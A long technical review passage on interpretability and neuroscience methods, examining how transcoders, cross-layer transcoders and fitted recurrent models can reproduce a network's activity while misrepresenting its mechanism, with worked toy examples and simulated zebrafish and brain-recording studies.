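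The monkeys' mistakes are more informative. If inhibition keeps irrelevant features from influencing the choice, it should be weaker when a monkey makes an error on a trial where motion and colour conflict. It was weaker for both monkeys in both contexts. But the fitted subspaces captured only 11% and 7% of the total variance in the recordings, so other mechanisms remain possible. Tolmachev and Engel say it is an open question whether two architectures that fit the same recordings equally well would converge on the same circuit. Fitting sigmoid circuits to these recordings would test this directly, because a sigmoid unit's activity has an upper limit but is never negative.

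### Shared fixed points

The best evidence that activation functions matter less than this comes from *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks for each of three tasks, using four recurrent architectures with either ReLU or tanh units, and examined which properties the networks shared.

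The geometry of the activity varied a lot. In one comparison, trained ReLU networks resembled untrained ReLU networks more than they resembled trained tanh networks. So a high similarity score between a model and a brain could reflect a similar activation function rather than a similar solution to the task.

The networks had much more in common when the researchers ignored geometry. In one task, the network receives brief pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and has to remember the last pulse on each. There are eight possible memories, and the example network described in detail stores each as a stable fixed point. Unstable fixed points between them direct activity from one memory to another. The researchers drew each network as a graph, with fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as edges. The graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions.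 In a second task, producing a sine wave of a given frequency, the fixed points also showed no systematic differences.

Tolmachev and Engel respond that such a graph leaves out where the fixed points are. Among their own networks, those with fixed points in different locations also had different circuits and responded differently to strong distractors. They also point out an exception to the universality in the third task of the 2019 study, where the network had to add up one of two noisy inputs depending on context. For that task, the graphs did cluster by activation function. It is the task most like the one for which Tolmachev and Engel extracted circuits.

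The memory task shows that networks with the same graph can be wired differently. A single tanh unit that excites itself with weight w rests where x = tanh(wx). For w = 2, it has two stable states, at about 0.96 and −0.96, so it can store one memory by itself. A single ReLU unit with constant input b rests where x = ReLU(wx + b). If w is below 1, it has only one resting state. If w is above 1, its activity either dies away or grows without limit. A tanh network can therefore do the task with three units, as Tolmachev and Engel note, while a ReLU network needs several units for each memory.

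The two studies are compatible if we separate their claims. "The network stores three bits as eight stable states" can be true of both a tanh and a ReLU network, and an explanatory model with the wrong activation function could reveal it. But a claim about which units maintain a memory, or what would happen if one of them failed, depends on the activation function.

However, matching the activation function is not enough to identify the mechanism. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 10,000 networks, each with two tanh units, to move from the state (1, 0) to the state (0, 1) in a fixed time. Some settled near the target, some oscillated permanently, and others passed through the target and decayed to zero.

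Larger networks trained with identical settings also reached different solutions. In a task that required comparing two pulses separated by a delay, some networks stored the strength of the first pulse as a nearly constant state and others as an oscillation. Both kinds worked in training, but an oscillating network's output also began to oscillate when the pulses were larger and the delays longer. Turner and colleagues attribute the contrast with the 2019 results to their choice of tasks and their use of unexpected inputs. An explanatory model with the right activation function therefore still needs testing outside the range it was fitted on.

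### Approximating a product with ReLUs

In language models, the mismatch is usually known in advance. A transcoder feature applies a threshold to one weighted sum, while a gated neuron computes σ(g)·u from two weighted sums, g and u. The common choices for σ, SiLU and GELU, are close to g when g is large, so a strongly active neuron approximately computes the product gu.

A sum of thresholded units can approximate a product, because a product is a difference of two squares:

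ug = ((u + g)² − (u − g)²)/4

Each square depends on only one weighted sum, u + g or u − g, and ReLUs can approximate a function of one variable with straight pieces. Suppose u and g both lie between −1 and 1. Then u + g and u − g lie between −2 and 2. If we divide that range into n equal pieces, each has width h = 4/n. Over a piece that starts at a, we replace the curve s² with the straight line between its endpoints. The line is too high by

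(s − a)(a + h − s)

This error is largest in the middle of the piece, where it equals h²/4, or 4/n². Each square is therefore too large by between 0 and 4/n². Subtracting one square from the other partly cancels the errors, so the difference is off by at most 4/n². Dividing by 4 leaves an error of at most 1/n² in the product.

An error of 0.01 therefore requires ten pieces, and so ten ReLU units, for each square. With two squares, the explainer uses twenty units to imitate one neuron. If the range of u and g is R times as wide, the error and the largest possible product both grow by a factor of R².

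The explainer predicts the effects of small changes less accurately than it predicts the output. Each straight piece has a constant slope, while the slope of the square keeps changing. With n pieces, the explainer can misestimate the product's response to a small change in u by almost 2/n. With ten pieces this is almost 0.2, or nearly twenty times the largest error in the output. Doubling the number of pieces cuts the output error to a quarter but only halves the slope error. A transcoder can therefore have a low reconstruction error and still predict the effects of interventions poorly.

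It also fails outside the fitted range, where the last straight piece continues but the square curves away. For u = g = 2, the twenty-unit explainer gives 2.8, while the true product is 4.

### One neuron as several features

Four pieces per square are enough to show what happens to a neuron inside a transcoder. The approximation of s² is then

ReLU(s) + 2 ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(−s) + 2 ReLU(−s − 1)

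We use this once for u + g and once for u − g. If u = g = 0.8, then u + g is 1.6 and u − g is 0. Two units are active, and they give 0.7 instead of the exact product, 0.64. If u changes to −0.8 and g stays the same, two other units are active instead and give −0.7. If u and g are both 0.4, only one of the first two units is active.

Someone who looked at the texts that activate each unit would see one feature for cases where u and g are both positive, and a rarer feature for strong cases of the same kind. They would see a similar pair for cases where u is negative and g is positive. A single neuron produces all four features, though they may look like separate concepts. They are split because the units use thresholds to imitate a product.

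A sparsity penalty makes a coarse split more likely. The twenty-unit version can have six units active at once for a single neuron, which is a lot when a transcoder may use only a few dozen features for a whole layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results are consistent with this. They matched a trained transcoder's features to individual neurons and found a median of two features per matched neuron, usually one for positive and one for negative activations, with an occasional extra copy. They also found that strongly active neurons mostly have a positive g, with u about equally often positive or negative. Two of the four sign combinations are therefore rare, so a transcoder gains little from having features for them.

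The directions of the features are less certain than the number. For any nonzero α,

ug = ((αu + g/α)² − (αu − g/α)²)/4

so features that read 2u + g/2 and 2u − g/2 could also reproduce the neuron. If u and g have the same range, α = 1 gives the smallest error bound for a given number of pieces, and α = 2 makes it about 56% larger. Shabalin and Piotrowski's measurements agree with α = 1. When neurons were strongly active, the input direction to which they were most sensitive was, on average, roughly the sum or the difference of the weight vectors for u and g. But this depends on u and g being of similar size. The features a transcoder learns therefore reflect the distribution of its training data as well as the neuron.

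### Explainers that multiply

An obvious alternative is to give the explainer units that multiply. Products might seem harder to interpret than thresholds, but they have one advantage. Suppose the input consists of features with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, which contribute to u with weights pᵢ and to g with weights qⱼ. Then

ug = Σᵢⱼ pᵢqⱼaᵢaⱼ

In a bilinear layer, each pair of features has a fixed weight, whatever else is in the input. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) argues that a ReLU layer can't be decomposed this way, because which units are above threshold depends on all the features together.

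Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, propose an explainer of this kind, which they call a MOLT:

ŷ = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

The first factor determines whether transform t is active and how strongly. The second applies a linear map to the layer's input x. If Vₜ is a single row and Uₜ a single column, the transform multiplies one gating signal by one weighted sum, as a gated neuron does. With the right φ, one transform can therefore compute exactly the function that twenty ReLU units only approximate.

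They mainly object that transcoders "shatter" computations into tiny pieces. When a language model added numbers, for example, the transcoder had features for specific cases, such as a 6 plus a 9 giving a final digit of 5. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers in a geometric structure that lets simple transformations carry out arithmetic. The transcoder's features form a lookup table that is accurate about individual sums but misses that structure.

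On a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, MOLTs had much lower error than transcoders with the same number of parameters and the same average number of active units. The smallest MOLTs outperformed transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In a separate 18-layer model, the MOLTs' Jacobians (the matrices of derivatives of each output with respect to each input) were substantially closer to the original layer's than the transcoders' were, and larger transcoders did worse on this measure than smaller ones.

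These comparisons don't isolate the effect of multiplication. The transforms in the best Haiku runs had ranks between 32 and 512, so one active transform can respond to changes in up to 512 independent directions, while an active transcoder feature responds to only one. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the better Jacobians to this difference in rank. Counting active units also favors MOLTs, because a transform of rank 512 takes much more work to understand than a single feature.

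"Sparse mixtures of linear transforms" describes the method as preliminary. Some transforms were easy to interpret, but others activated on common words such as "is" or repeated information the features already contained. For instance, a "France" transform connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. MOLTs also don't provide representations of their own, so researchers must combine them with another tool such as an SAE.

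A closer test of the activation function comes from Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*. Their explainer, a mixture of decoders (MxD), keeps a hidden layer of about the same size as the original, with the original kind of activation function. A sparse set of "experts" then rescales the result:

ŷ = (Σₙ aₙcₙ) ⊙ Dz, where z = φ(Ex)

The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication, and only a few of the coefficients aₙ are nonzero for any token. For GPT-2 and two Pythia models, which have ungated layers, φ is the GELU function. For a Llama model, the hidden layer is gated. MxDs preserved the models' predictions better than transcoders at every level of sparsity tested, and their features did about as well in probing and steering tests. When Oldfield and colleagues used ReLU in the hidden layer instead, the explainers were much less accurate. This is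 good evidence that a matching activation function helps, since the ReLU version keeps the hidden units and sparse experts.

MxDs achieve this accuracy with a hidden layer z that is dense, like that of the original MLP. If one expert stayed on at a constant level and the others contributed nothing, an MxD could copy the original layer exactly without explaining any of it. Trained MxDs did learn a shared expert that performs a common transformation, which the other active experts adjust for particular tokens. The experts can therefore show when the layer changes what it does, but the hidden units that do most of the computing are no easier to interpret than the original neurons.

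## Depth and the number of computational steps

An explainer can have the right activation function and still apply it the wrong number of times. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are particularly prone to this because their features can write to later layers as well as their own. A CLT can therefore compute a result in one step that the target network computes in two.

### A target with two steps

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, researchers demonstrated this on a network small enough to check by hand. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The answer is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The researchers chose the weights themselves, so they knew the mechanism. The first layer has four ReLU neurons:

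e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1; if they are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For the input (1, −1, −1, 1), both pairs differ. The neurons e and h are 1, their sum is 2, and i is 1, meaning true. For (1, −1, 1, 1), only the first pair differs. Only e is active in the first layer, so i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, meaning false.

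The researchers then trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. It reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, but only eight features were ever active, all in the first layer. Four corresponded to the four inputs for which the answer is true. The other four each detected a pair whose members were equal, and cancelled the matching intermediate results. Together, the eight features formed a lookup table from the inputs to the values of all five neurons.

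One can write an exact table of this kind with ordinary ReLUs. Let p = a − b and q = c − d. Four features cover the true cases:

P₁ = ReLU(p + q), P₂ = ReLU(p − q), P₃ = ReLU(q − p), P₄ = ReLU(−p − q)

Another four detect equal pairs:

M₁ = ReLU(a + b − 1), M₂ = ReLU(−a − b − 1), M₃ = ReLU(c + d − 1), M₄ = ReLU(−c − d − 1)

The decoders then give e and i as

e = 1/2 + (P₁ + P₂ − P₃ − P₄)/8 − (M₁ + M₂)/2

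i = 2 − (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄)/4 − (M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + M₄)

with similar sums for f, g and h. For the true input, p is 2 and q is −2, so P₂ is 4 and everything else is 0. This gives e = 1 and i = 1. For the false input, p is 2 and q is 0, so P₁ and P₂ are both 2 and M₃ is 1. This gives e = 1 and i = 0. These are not the trained CLT's weights, but the pattern of activity is the same, with one active feature on true inputs and two or three on false ones.

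We can see the difference by running the true input and setting e to 0 before the second layer reads it. In the target, the sum falls from 2 to 1 and i becomes 0. In the table, i stays at 1 because the first-layer features have already written it without using e.

The researchers also trained ordinary transcoders, one per layer, on the same network. The second-layer transcoder took no shortcut and learned to read only e, f, g and h, as the target does. Per-layer transcoders can still take shortcuts, because the residual stream also carries a, b, c and d at the second layer.

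### Why extra decoders are cheap

The researchers argue that a sparsity penalty often encourages shortcuts, even though shallow networks usually need more units than deep ones. The penalty discourages features from being active, but an active feature can write to further layers with little extra penalty. In TopK CLTs, which keep a fixed number of the most active features and set the rest to zero, there is no extra penalty. In ReLU and JumpReLU CLTs (JumpReLU returns its input above a learned threshold and zero below it), the penalty depends on the length of all the feature's decoders joined into one vector. Nine decoders of length 1 have a joint length of only 3, whereas nine separate features with one decoder each would have a total length of 9.

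The same arithmetic applies to the toy target. On the true input, e, h and i are all 1. If the penalty is activation times decoder length, three features that each copy one neuron would incur a total penalty of 3. A single feature that is active only on this input and writes all three values would incur a penalty of √3, or about 1.73. On 12 of the 16 inputs, at least one neuron is active, so a table with one feature for each of those inputs would have 0.75 active features on average. Features that copied the target's five neurons would average 1.25.

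However, the trained CLT did not learn this sparser table. It had about two active features per input, more than it would have needed to copy the neurons, so the number of active features can't fully explain why training produced a table in this case. Gradient descent may find such a table more easily.

A table also grows exponentially with the number of pairs. If the target checked n pairs instead of two, it would need 2n + 1 neurons, while a table would need an entry for each of the 2ⁿ true cases. For 20 pairs, the target would need 41 neurons and the table more than a million entries. A CLT for a language model cannot store that many cases, but it only has to cover those that are common in its training text.

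### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma

To look for signs of the same shortcut in real language models, the researchers trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and roughly 12 to 15 of them active. In the CLTs, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, which they trained jointly to make the comparison fair, had similar numbers of active features in every layer.

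We would expect this if early features did the computation of later layers, but CLTs are also partly meant to produce it. Several layers in a row may strengthen the same feature, and a CLT should represent that feature once, at the start, instead of again in each layer. Early activity alone does not distinguish this from a shortcut. To tell them apart, the researchers propose breaking the connection between the layers in the target. The behaviour should survive if later layers only add more of the same feature, and fail if they transform an intermediate result.

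They also traced which features contributed to the most likely next token in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The cumulative contribution rose fairly steadily with depth when they used per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers when they used a CLT. Different groups trained these explainers, so this comparison is less controlled than the one in GPT-2.

The most detailed case concerns the MIT License, a standard software licence that Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the next word is "sell". In late layers, the per-layer transcoders had one group of features that promoted any form of the word "sell" and another that responded to lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more such verbs. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers moderately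 reversed the effect of these features, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention worked on a licence they had invented.

They found no counterpart in the CLT to the verb features. Its features for "sell" connected mainly to features in the first two layers that identified particular tokens or were active almost everywhere. Someone who read only the CLT would conclude that Gemma had memorised the passage and looked up the answer, while a reader of the per-layer transcoders would conclude that it used its general knowledge of grammar, with some memorised corrections.

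The steering results favour the grammatical account, since they came from Gemma itself and held for text it could not have memorised. But the researchers do not call this proof, because nobody knows the true circuit. The CLT could be right about the memorised licence, and the per-layer transcoders could have added a step that Gemma does not use there.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, provides another check by testing a CLT on a task whose mechanism is partly known. The researchers trained the CLT on GPT-2 small and gave the model prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which it should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had traced this ability to neurons that promote years after the input year and suppress years before it. The CLT's features were relevant to the task but worked differently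 from these neurons. One promoted large numbers whatever the input year, so it could promote 62 even when the input year was 90. Another was active only for input years between 6 and 14. The researchers chose these features using a single prompt and examined each one in isolation, so a combination of features might still behave like the neurons.

In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally outperformed per-layer transcoders on GPT-2, even with equal numbers of parameters. They measured this with the replacement score, which is higher when more of the paths from input to output run through features instead of error terms. The result is useful evidence of coverage, but errors can enter a path with fewer steps at fewer points, so a shortcut could raise the score.

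Their review also includes an example with a visible intermediate step. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma 2 2B activated features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin". The graph also contained direct paths from Dallas to Austin. A model could easily use both routes, but one would have to suppress the Texas features in the model to find out how much it relies on each.

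### Whether the route matters if the outputs match

One reader of the toy-model work asked for inputs on which the CLT and the target disagree, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. The handwritten table is badly wrong when all four inputs are 0. Every neuron in the target is then 0, but the table gives i = 2.

Another reader thought that a one-layer CLT could be faithful on this task and asked whether the difference in circuits would then matter. The researchers replied that a CLT is supposed to show how the target solved the task, so perfect reconstruction is not the goal. Two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

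In this example, if the inputs can be any real numbers, an explainer with only one layer must give some wrong outputs. The output of a ReLU feature bends where its weighted sum crosses zero, by the same amount all along that boundary. The target's i bends at c − d = 2 as long as a − b is between −1 and 1, but if a − b is 1.5, i starts to rise at c − d = 1.5 and doesn't bend at 2. No finite set of first-layer features can reproduce a bend that stops partway along a boundary.

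The first reader cared about faithfulness only because unfaithful circuits lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. That standard is reasonable for someone who will only observe the model, but editing it requires more than correct predictions, as the two networks for the absolute value showed.

There are several possible remedies, but little evidence that they work. The researchers suggest penalising the length of each decoder separately, so that nine decoders would incur a penalty of 9 instead of 3. A reader who had tried something similar on CLTs for the Qwen 3 language models saw little change in how activity was spread across layers. Letting each feature write only to the next few layers would prevent the longest shortcuts, though a feature could still skip a step within its range.

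### Matching the state at every layer

As Olah argued, having to match the target after every step limits how far a transcoder can diverge from it. This is a good argument for per-layer transcoders, each of which gets the target's real activations as input.

The argument is weaker for CLTs. They too have to predict the output of every layer, and the lookup table does so perfectly, matching e, f, g and h in the first layer and i in the second, but it misrepresents where i comes from. In terms of Olah's comparison with sorting programs, a program could compute all the memory states at the start and then display them one at a time. It would match a real sorting program after every step without doing any sorting between steps.

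### Replacing the brain with a known network

Neuroscientists have less evidence, because they usually can't break a chosen connection and check whether their model predicts the effect. They often rely on how well a network predicts neural recordings, and some have drawn conclusions about the brain's architecture from those scores. For example, one group argued for recurrent connections in the ventral pathway partly because recurrent networks predicted its neurons better.

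Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested whether scores for predicting brain activity can support conclusions about architecture. They began by comparing 15 convolutional networks and transformers on Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. The scores were nearly tied in three of the four brain areas, with standard deviations of about 0.02. They varied more in the fourth area, V1, where the three best networks all had a front end designed to copy known properties of V1. This is some evidence that the right form helps when researchers know what to build in, although the front end copies V1's response properties as well as its general structure.

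The ties have two possible explanations. The architectures might be equally good models of the brain, or the scores might be unable to tell them apart. Han and colleagues separated these explanations by replacing the brain with a network they knew. They used six architectures:

- AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks, and ResNet18 also has connections that skip layers.
- CORnet-S is a recurrent network designed as a model of the visual cortex.
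- ViT-B/32 is a transformer, which uses attention to combine information from different parts of an image.
- MLP-Mixer-B/16 alternates between mixing information across image patches and mixing features within each patch.

The researchers used each of the six networks in turn as the target and tested how well all six predicted its activity. The candidate with the target's architecture had usually started training from different random weights, so it was not an exact copy, except in the case of the mixer, where the weights were identical. Conditions were otherwise much better than in real experiments. The activity contained no noise, the right architecture was always among the candidates, and the researchers sampled 3,000 units from each target layer, while real studies typically record a few hundred neurons.

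With linear regression, the architecture that matched the target had the highest median score for most layers. But for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a different architecture scored highest. When ResNet18 was the target, the highest score sometimes went to CORnet-S, which is recurrent. A scientist who trusted the score would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 had recurrent connections.

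An unfolded recurrent network is easy to confuse with a ResNet because both apply a series of similar steps. But the weights in ResNet18 differ from step to step, so the two networks represent different wiring even if their activity is similar. Recurrence is even harder to infer when many of the neurons that might form the loop are unrecorded.

Han and colleagues also tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which involves no fitted map. It compares which images produce similar activity in each network:

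CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here X and Y contain the two networks' responses, with one row per image and each unit's average subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating either network's activation space doesn't change the score, but stretching it in one direction does. The right architecture had the highest CKA score for every target, although some wrong ones came close. The gap widened when the researchers included every unit in the target layer.

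### Looking for a type of architecture

These tests were also easier than studying a real brain, because no candidate model will match the brain in every detail. Neuroscientists therefore usually ask about a broad design principle, such as whether the brain does something like convolution or attention. A useful method should answer that question even if every candidate has the wrong number of layers.

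Han and colleagues therefore removed the exact architecture from the candidates and compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 vision transformers. The targets were two convolutional networks and one transformer. The scores of the two groups overlapped in most layers. For ResNet34, the regression scores of the two groups did not differ significantly in six layers, and the CKA scores did not differ significantly in seven. In such cases, the conclusion could depend on which few networks from each group a researcher tested.

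The targets were also easier to identify with photographs and pictures of synthetic objects than with textures and noise, even for early layers. Han and colleagues therefore recommend more natural images. But there were only 135 texture and noise images, compared with 3,000 or more in the other sets, so the number of images could account for part of the difference.

Han and colleagues' most discouraging result is that AlexNet predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet with different starting weights. Even the right architecture might therefore not score much higher. They conclude that architecture needs separate tests, using anatomy or specially designed stimuli. For instance, if distant parts of an image influence each other's processing at an early stage, a purely local network is the wrong model.

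### Attempts to improve identification

Later studies suggest that some differences are easier to detect. Gamal, Ehab and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics Based Neural Encoding with Inter-Intra Region Connectivity*, used known networks as targets to test whether regression can distinguish models trained on video from those trained on single images. Regression distinguished them for both transformer targets, but it failed in the early layers of a convolutional video model, and the difference was significant in only three layers of ResNet-50, an image model. In most visual areas, video models also predicted human brain responses to short clips better than image models did. The tests on known networks make this result more credible as evidence that the brain represents motion, but they don't identify the circuit that computes it.

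A different approach is to change the measure. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared 35 vision models, all trained on the same set of images. They grouped the models into families by architecture and by whether training had used labels. They then calculated how well each measure separated the families:

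d′ = (average similarity within families − average similarity between families) / typical spread

Linear regression had a d′ of 2.09. Procrustes alignment, which allows only rotations and reflections, scored 2.96, and soft matching of individual units scored 3.59. CKA scored 3.91, and representational similarity analysis, a related comparison of distances between images, scored 3.95. Stricter comparisons preserved more of the differences between families. Combining all the measures raised d′ to 12.42, but the method strengthens links that appear in several measures, so some of the increase probably comes from sharpening groups that were already visible.

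However, an analysis that separates families of networks may still fail to identify their architectures. In the combined analysis, convolutional networks trained without labels grouped with transformers also trained without labels, rather than with other convolutional networks. Two systems can therefore look alike because they learned in a similar way, even if they compute with different operations. In an earlier version of the study, *Measuring the Measures* (2025), Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their benchmark assumes models from the same family should be more alike, which may not be true.

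More data may not solve the problem either. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) used judgments about photographs instead of brain recordings. In each trial, a person saw three objects and picked the odd one out. They fitted linear maps from 20 vision models to about 4.5 million of these judgments. They then generated artificial judgments from each fitted model, with as much variability as real people show, and tested whether the model that generated them would predict them best.

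With 100,000 trials, the method recovered the right model less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million, less than 80% of the time. Chance was 5%, so the method was informative, but its errors were systematic. It repeatedly selected one particular model for data that other models had generated. Giving all the models the same number of features did not help. In a larger set of 30 models, the method identified the type of architecture, convolutional or transformer, only 70.3% of the time.

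Restricting the fitted map made the models easier to tell apart but worse at predicting human judgments. Choosing the map by predictive accuracy alone would therefore make the models hard to distinguish. Avitan and Golan don't claim that the problem is equally severe for neural recordings, which contain far more information per trial. They recommend choosing stimuli on which the models disagree, as Han and colleagues suggested.

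Researchers can also limit how many of a model's units the map may use. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) confirms that models with the same architecture and training data tend to get similar scores on visual cortex. But two models can make identical predictions even if one has the information in a single unit and the other spreads it over a hundred. When the researchers allowed only a few units, differences between models appeared in V2, mostly in how much the best few units could predict. Limiting the units reveals a difference in format that ordinary regression hides, but it doesn't show how many steps each model took to produce that format.

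The strongest improvement came from building known structure into the explanatory model. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), researchers fitted models to activity from a simulated zebrafish with a known circuit, in which one population of neurons sends a regular pattern of excitation and inhibition to another. An unconstrained model largely missed these connections and relied on loops within the receiving population, much as regression had made ResNet18 look like a recurrent network. A model with built-in structural assumptions recovered both the signs and the relative strengths of the connections. When the researchers pushed the system into an extreme state and let it recover, this model closely followed the true circuit, while the unconstrained one oscillated.

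## Recurrence, wiring and unrecorded neurons

In the simulated zebrafish, researchers could record every unit in the circuit. In a real brain, even a recording of tens of thousands of neurons misses most of a typical cortical circuit. A model fitted to such a recording can contain connections and slow dynamics that the circuit lacks. But neuroscientists can sometimes measure wiring, which is part of functional form. They have traced fruit fly circuits with electron microscopes, so they can build the true connections into an explainer instead of inferring them from activity.

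### Two neurons and a hidden third

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 have no connection between them, but a third neuron excites both with weight w. We record only the first two. All three follow the linear equation

τ dx/dt = −x + Bx + noise

where B holds the connections and the noise is independent and equally strong in each neuron. We then fit a network of two neurons that obey the same equation, so the explainer's units have the right form. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, derive the weights that such a fit approaches as the recording gets longer. Without a penalty on large weights, they are

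Â = (BS)ₒ (Sₒ)⁻¹

Here S is the covariance matrix of the whole circuit, and the subscript o means that we keep only the rows and columns of the recorded neurons.

If we scale the noise so that an isolated neuron has variance 1, each recorded neuron has variance 1 + w²/2, and their covariance is w²/2. All four entries of (BS)ₒ are also w²/2. The four fitted weights are then all equal to

w² / (2(1 + w²))

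For w = 3, each neuron appears to excite both itself and the other with a weight of 0.45. Because of these loops, activity shared by the two neurons decays in the explainer with a time constant of (1 + w²)τ, or 10τ, although nothing in the target has a time constant longer than τ.

The explainer reproduces the neurons' variances and their correlation of 0.82 exactly, but it predicts the effects of interventions incorrectly. If we hold neuron 1 at 1, the explainer predicts that neuron 2 will rise to an average of 0.82, but neuron 2 still averages 0 in the target.

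Correlations over time would also expose the error in this example. The correlation between the two neurons' summed activity and its value 5τ earlier is 0.04 in the target but 0.61 in the explainer. This check is less useful when a signal passes through many unrecorded neurons in turn, because the target's recorded activity then lasts too.

Unrecorded neurons can also make a circuit look faster than it is. Suppose one recorded and one unrecorded neuron excite each other with weight 0.9. The target's longest time constant is 10τ. The formula gives the recorded neuron a self-connection of 0.81, and so a time constant of about 5τ. The recorded neuron has no such self-connection in the target, but the target does have slow dynamics, and the explainer underestimates how slow they are.

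### False line attractors

Some neural circuits keep a running total of their input, for instance when an animal weighs evidence before a decision. One candidate mechanism is a line attractor, a line of states along which activity stays wherever the input has pushed it. Another is a feedforward chain, which passes the signal from one pattern of activity to the next. No pattern in the chain sustains itself, so the memory fades once the signal reaches the end.

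Qian and colleagues simulated both circuits with 500 neurons each, recorded 25 of them, and fitted a linear model with five hidden dimensions. The model fitted both recordings very well and indicated that both circuits were line attractors. Its longest time constant was more than 64 times the second longest in each case. Earlier studies had taken a ratio above 2 as a sign of an approximate line attractor.

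The explainer has too few units to hold a long memory by passing activity from one to the next, so it can match the slow activity only with a loop. Qian and colleagues prove this for a simple chain driven by noise. As the chain gets longer and the number of recorded neurons stays fixed, the fitted model approaches a short chain whose first neuron excites itself with a weight of 1. They also prove that the fit never overestimates the longest time constant if the target's connections are symmetric and the recording is long enough. A fitted line attractor is therefore good evidence of one in the target only if there is already reason to think the connections are roughly symmetric.

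The problem remained when both networks used nonlinear (tanh) units: the explainers sometimes had stable oscillations that the target lacked. This happened with four different fitting methods, and the errors persisted when the researchers gave the explainer extra units to stand in for the unrecorded neurons. The usual preference for simple models makes the problem worse, because researchers often choose the smallest number of dimensions that accounts for most of the variance. Here that would be at most two for either circuit, but a chain needs many.

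This matters for claims about real brains. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, based their conclusion on a dynamical model fitted to recordings. They say that a definitive test requires perturbing the neurons, because only that can show whether the persistent activity arises within the region or depends on input from elsewhere. Some of the same researchers have since begun such experiments. Qian and colleagues consider it an open question how precisely experimenters must target the stimulation to distinguish a line attractor from a chain.

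Perturbing a network is not enough to identify its dynamics if the explanatory model cannot express them. In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) simulated three accounts of decision-making: decay to a single resting state, a line attractor, and a system with two stable states. Without perturbation, these can produce indistinguishable activity. For the system with two stable states, a nonlinear model trained without perturbations failed to recover the transitions between the states, and a linear model trained with perturbations merged the two states into one. Only a nonlinear model trained with perturbations recovered all three systems.

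### What activity reveals about recurrence

A recording may provide little evidence about whether a circuit has recurrent connections. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* fits a network model to activity in the motor cortex. The model fit about equally well with no recurrent connections and with strong ones, because different inputs from outside the network could compensate.

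Some statistics distinguish weak from strong recurrence better than others. In *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, a weakly recurrent model could match the neurons' variances and average covariance if it received stronger external noise, but only a strongly recurrent model could match how widely the covariances varied from pair to pair. This conclusion assumes that the external noise is uncorrelated, which was not true in the three-neuron example, where the hidden input was shared.

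Strong recurrence also makes individual connections harder to infer. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* shows that unrecorded activity that is correlated over time biases estimates of how neurons affect each other, and that the bias is worse when the true coupling is stronger. Under ideal conditions, however, *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* reports misclassifying fewer than 1% of the connections in a simulated network of 1,000 neurons.

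The number of neurons one needs also depends on how slow the dynamics are. In a simple model with two stable states, Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, found that the error in the recovered growth rate is proportional to

T / √N

where T is the timescale of the dynamics and N is the number of recorded neurons, as long as N is a small fraction of the network. Dynamics that are ten times slower therefore require a hundred times as many neurons for the same error. Dinc and colleagues suggest that predicting activity over seconds may require recordings from millions of neurons, although thousands may be enough to read out what a circuit represents at a given moment.

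### Wiring in the simulated zebrafish

The zebrafish study removes the problem of unrecorded neurons and still finds false loops. The target's 36 units process moving patterns and control swimming. A language model wrote and revised candidate explainers as computer code, and an automated search favoured those that best predicted activity. The researchers trained the candidates under three visual conditions and kept a fourth for testing.

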